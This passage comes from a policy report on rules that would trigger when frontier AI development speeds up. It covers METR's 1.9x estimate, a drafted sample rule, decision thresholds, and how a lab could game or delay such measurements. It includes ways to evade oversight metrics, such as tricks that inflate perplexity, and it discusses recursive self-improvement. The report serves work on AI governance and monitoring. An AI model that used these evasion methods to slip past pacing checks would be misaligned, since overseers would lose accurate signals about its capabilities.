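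The summary also includes a table of Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. The table below converts that comparison into baseline years, using 0.022 a year for the loss and 13.6 points a year for the AECI, the pace of Anthropic's frontier before Mythos Preview.

| Step | Fall in loss | Baseline years by loss | Rise in AECI | Baseline years by AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | About 0 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
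| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 22 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.7 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, although their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished them.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the proposal but rank it below other ways of slowing down. They note that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. They also worry about an *overhang*, in which researchers keep finding better methods while the limit is in force, so that capabilities could jump when a company breaks the limit or regulators relax it. Further training might also turn existing pretrained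 models into superhuman AI researchers, whatever the limit on perplexity.

Anthropic has suggested watching the research process itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wants to notice when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading them. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

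The share of research that AI performs doesn't measure speed, but it could rise steadily while progress stayed level, so it would reveal the dependence on AI that the doubling rule misses. Outsiders can verify computing power more easily than the other two, although Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it allocates computing power.

A rule could also trigger on how much faster researchers work, but estimates of the speed-up needed to double AI progress differ too much. Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's guess of about 5 times. He believes the AI Futures Project's model would imply about 8 times, while Anthropic's own estimate was about 40. The twelvefold speed-up that staff reported in October would trigger a rule based on either of the lower figures, but not one based on Anthropic's.

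Amodei has proposed a limit that needs less measurement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a company takes 120 days to build each model, a 75-day wait would cut its pace by up to 38%. The cut would be smaller in practice, because people and older models would keep working. Someone would also need an index to decide which models are "much stronger".

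The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At twice the normal pace, three baseline years of progress would happen in that time.

### Economic triggers

Governments have used rules triggered by an index for decades. US Social Security pensions have risen automatically with consumer prices since 1975. Each adjustment is based on how average prices from July to September compare with the same quarter of the last year that led to an increase. After prices fell in 2009, pensions stayed level until prices passed their 2008 peak.

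Congress's first formula for adjusting pensions for inflation, from 1972, compensated new pensioners too much, and Congress rewrote it in 1977. Bias in the index also compounds. If prices rose 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the index, as the Boskin Commission estimated, pensions would be about 24% too high after 20 years.

Revisions to the underlying data are a problem too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising the chained price index used to set American tax brackets for months after first publishing it. The tax law specifies which published values count, so that later revisions don't reopen old tax years. When the Bureau found an error in a different price index in 2000, Congress had to pass a law to raise the previous pension increase from 2.4% to 2.5%.

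A formula can also produce a result nobody intended. British state pensions rise by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. In 2021, earnings appeared to grow by more than 8%, mostly because they were recovering from the pandemic, so the government suspended the earnings part for a year. A rule for AI needs a similar exception for distorted readings, but whoever invokes it should have to publish the reading and the reason for setting it aside.

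Economic growth would be a slow trigger for an AI safety rule. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year at the start of a quarter, and a rule trips when output is 10% higher than a year earlier. Output would be about 8% higher than a year earlier after one quarter and 15% higher after two. The first official estimate appears about four weeks after a quarter ends, so the rule would trip after about seven months. A gradual take-off would trip it later still. Revisions can also delay a trigger. The official growth rate for the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4% to 4.3%, so a rule set at 4% would have tripped only after the revision.

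Economic triggers make more sense for economic responses than for safety ones. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. A similar rule could extend unemployment benefits if AI displaced many workers. The Sahm rule triggered in 2024 and no recession followed, but mistaken payments are tolerable. A safety rule that triggered by mistake might halt development needlessly, and missing a real signal could be far worse.

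### Drafting the rule

These cases suggest seven decisions for anyone who drafts a trigger, and the text of the rule should record all of them.

1. **Index.** Name the tests and the version. If new tests replace saturated ones, calculate the result with both sets for a while, so that a change of tests can't look like a change of pace.
2. **Baseline.** Give its dates. If the index changes, recalculate the baseline rate on the new index for the same dates.
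3. **Window.** Say how much recent data sets the current rate. If models appear at regular intervals, the uncertainty in a fitted slope shrinks with the length of the window to the power 1.5, so a three-month window is eight times as uncertain as a twelve-month one.
4. **Unreleased models.** Include them, since they do much of the research, and date each one by its first use in research. METR dated models by when most staff could use them, but under such a rule a company could delay the date by restricting a model to a small team.
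5. **Decision rule.** Say how likely it must be that the pace has passed the threshold.
6. **Measurer.** Choose someone who doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and guarantee that person's access in advance.
7. **Response.** Say what happens, who can order it and what ends it.

The response should end when safeguards are in place, as in Pachocki's proposal, and not when the rate of progress falls. If a company stops developing models, its rate falls to zero, and a rule based only on the current rate would let it start again at once. The company would then make a jump and trigger the rule again.

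A rule drafted this way could read:

> The company scores every model it has used in research on the test set of 1 January 2027 and fits a line to the scores by date of first use. The baseline is the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 on the same tests. Each month, an outside evaluator with full access to the scores estimates the chance that the slope over the past year is at least twice the baseline. If the chance reaches 25%, the company shows the evaluator its plans for the next model and begins the security work listed in the annex. If it reaches 50%, the company trains no stronger model until the evaluator confirms that the listed safeguards work.

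The two percentages are policy choices and could reasonably be different.

### Applying it to an estimate of 1.9

METR's estimate of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is close enough to 2 that the outcome depends on the decision rule. If 1.9 is the median and the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, but wider on the upper side, the true multiple has about a 40% chance of being above 2.

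| Decision rule | Figure | Does it trip? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The best estimate rounds to 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The whole interval is above 2 | Starts at 1.5 | No |
| Some of the interval is above 2 | Ends at 2.8 | Yes |
| The pace has more likely than not doubled | 40% | No |
| There is at least a one-in-four chance | 40% | Yes |
| The best estimate with all developers' models is at least 2 | 1.4 | No |
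| At least one of METR's alternative analyses gives 2 | Up to 2.9 | Yes |

Much of the public disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" follows from the best estimate in its August report, while METR's "plausible" means something closer to "the data can't rule out a doubling." Anthropic's policy doesn't specify either standard.

The choice can be made explicit by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let P be the chance that the pace has doubled, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real doubling. Tripping the rule is better on average if

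$$P \times M > (1-P)\times F$$

When P is 40%, the rule should trip if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. People who fear losing control of AI will put that ratio much higher, but people who expect the response to hand the lead to a less careful competitor may not.

The choice of decision rule also changes the effective threshold. If the interval always has the same proportions as METR's, a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 triggers only at an estimate of about 2.5, while a rule that requires only part of it to be above 2 triggers at about 1.4. The first rule rewards a company for poor data, because a wide interval keeps the rule from triggering. The second rewards good data, because a company moving at 1.5 times its old pace can avoid a false alarm by measuring more precisely. This is a strong reason to prefer the second rule, or one with a probability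 threshold below one half, when the company controls the data.

### Gaming, redaction and late detection

A company can lower its rate multiple without falsifying anything. It can keep using saturated tests, which make recent gains look small. It can retest older models with better prompts, which raises their scores and sometimes corrects a real error. It can also argue that AI contributed little until recently, so more fast months count toward the baseline. An evaluator can catch most of this if the company must also publish the result under the old method whenever it changes methods.

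The company can also change the rule. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised the automated research threshold in two of the four updates. It published the changes and gave sensible reasons for them. Still, a rule that its author can rewrite is a weaker constraint than a law or a contract. One remedy would be to require a delay or an outside body's consent before changes take effect.

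A company raising money, by contrast, has a reason to describe its progress as fast, though it also has a legal duty to warn investors of serious risks. Anthropic's public estimates may therefore depend partly on whether it is writing for investors or about safety.

Redaction makes all of this harder to check. In METR's October assessment, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Anthropic's policy allows redactions but requires the company to disclose each one and give at least 200 employees the full risk report. The policy also requires external reviewers to assess the redactions and lets them publish criticism that leaves out confidential details.

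A private version can also hide a weak argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, even though METR also saw nonpublic material. With an index, a company could publish each model's score and date without revealing how it trained the model, and anyone could then recalculate the rate multiple. Scores for unreleased models would give competitors some information, but publishing them after three months would reduce the damage.

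The remaining problem is delay. If the pace doubles overnight, its average over the past year takes twelve months to reach twice the baseline, and by then two baseline years of progress have taken place. Fitting a bend to the data, as METR did, can detect the change sooner but also requires choosing where the bend falls.

Reporting takes more time. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Each covers its models up to 30 days before publication, and external reviewers then have 30 days to comment. If a model crossed the threshold the day after one report's cut-off, the public might not see an outside review for eight months, which is sixteen baseline months at the doubled pace. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the company again makes that judgement itself.

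METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven baseline months of progress in that time. If the pace is rising and a drafter can't shorten this delay, the rule has to trigger at a multiple somewhat below the one that would be dangerous.
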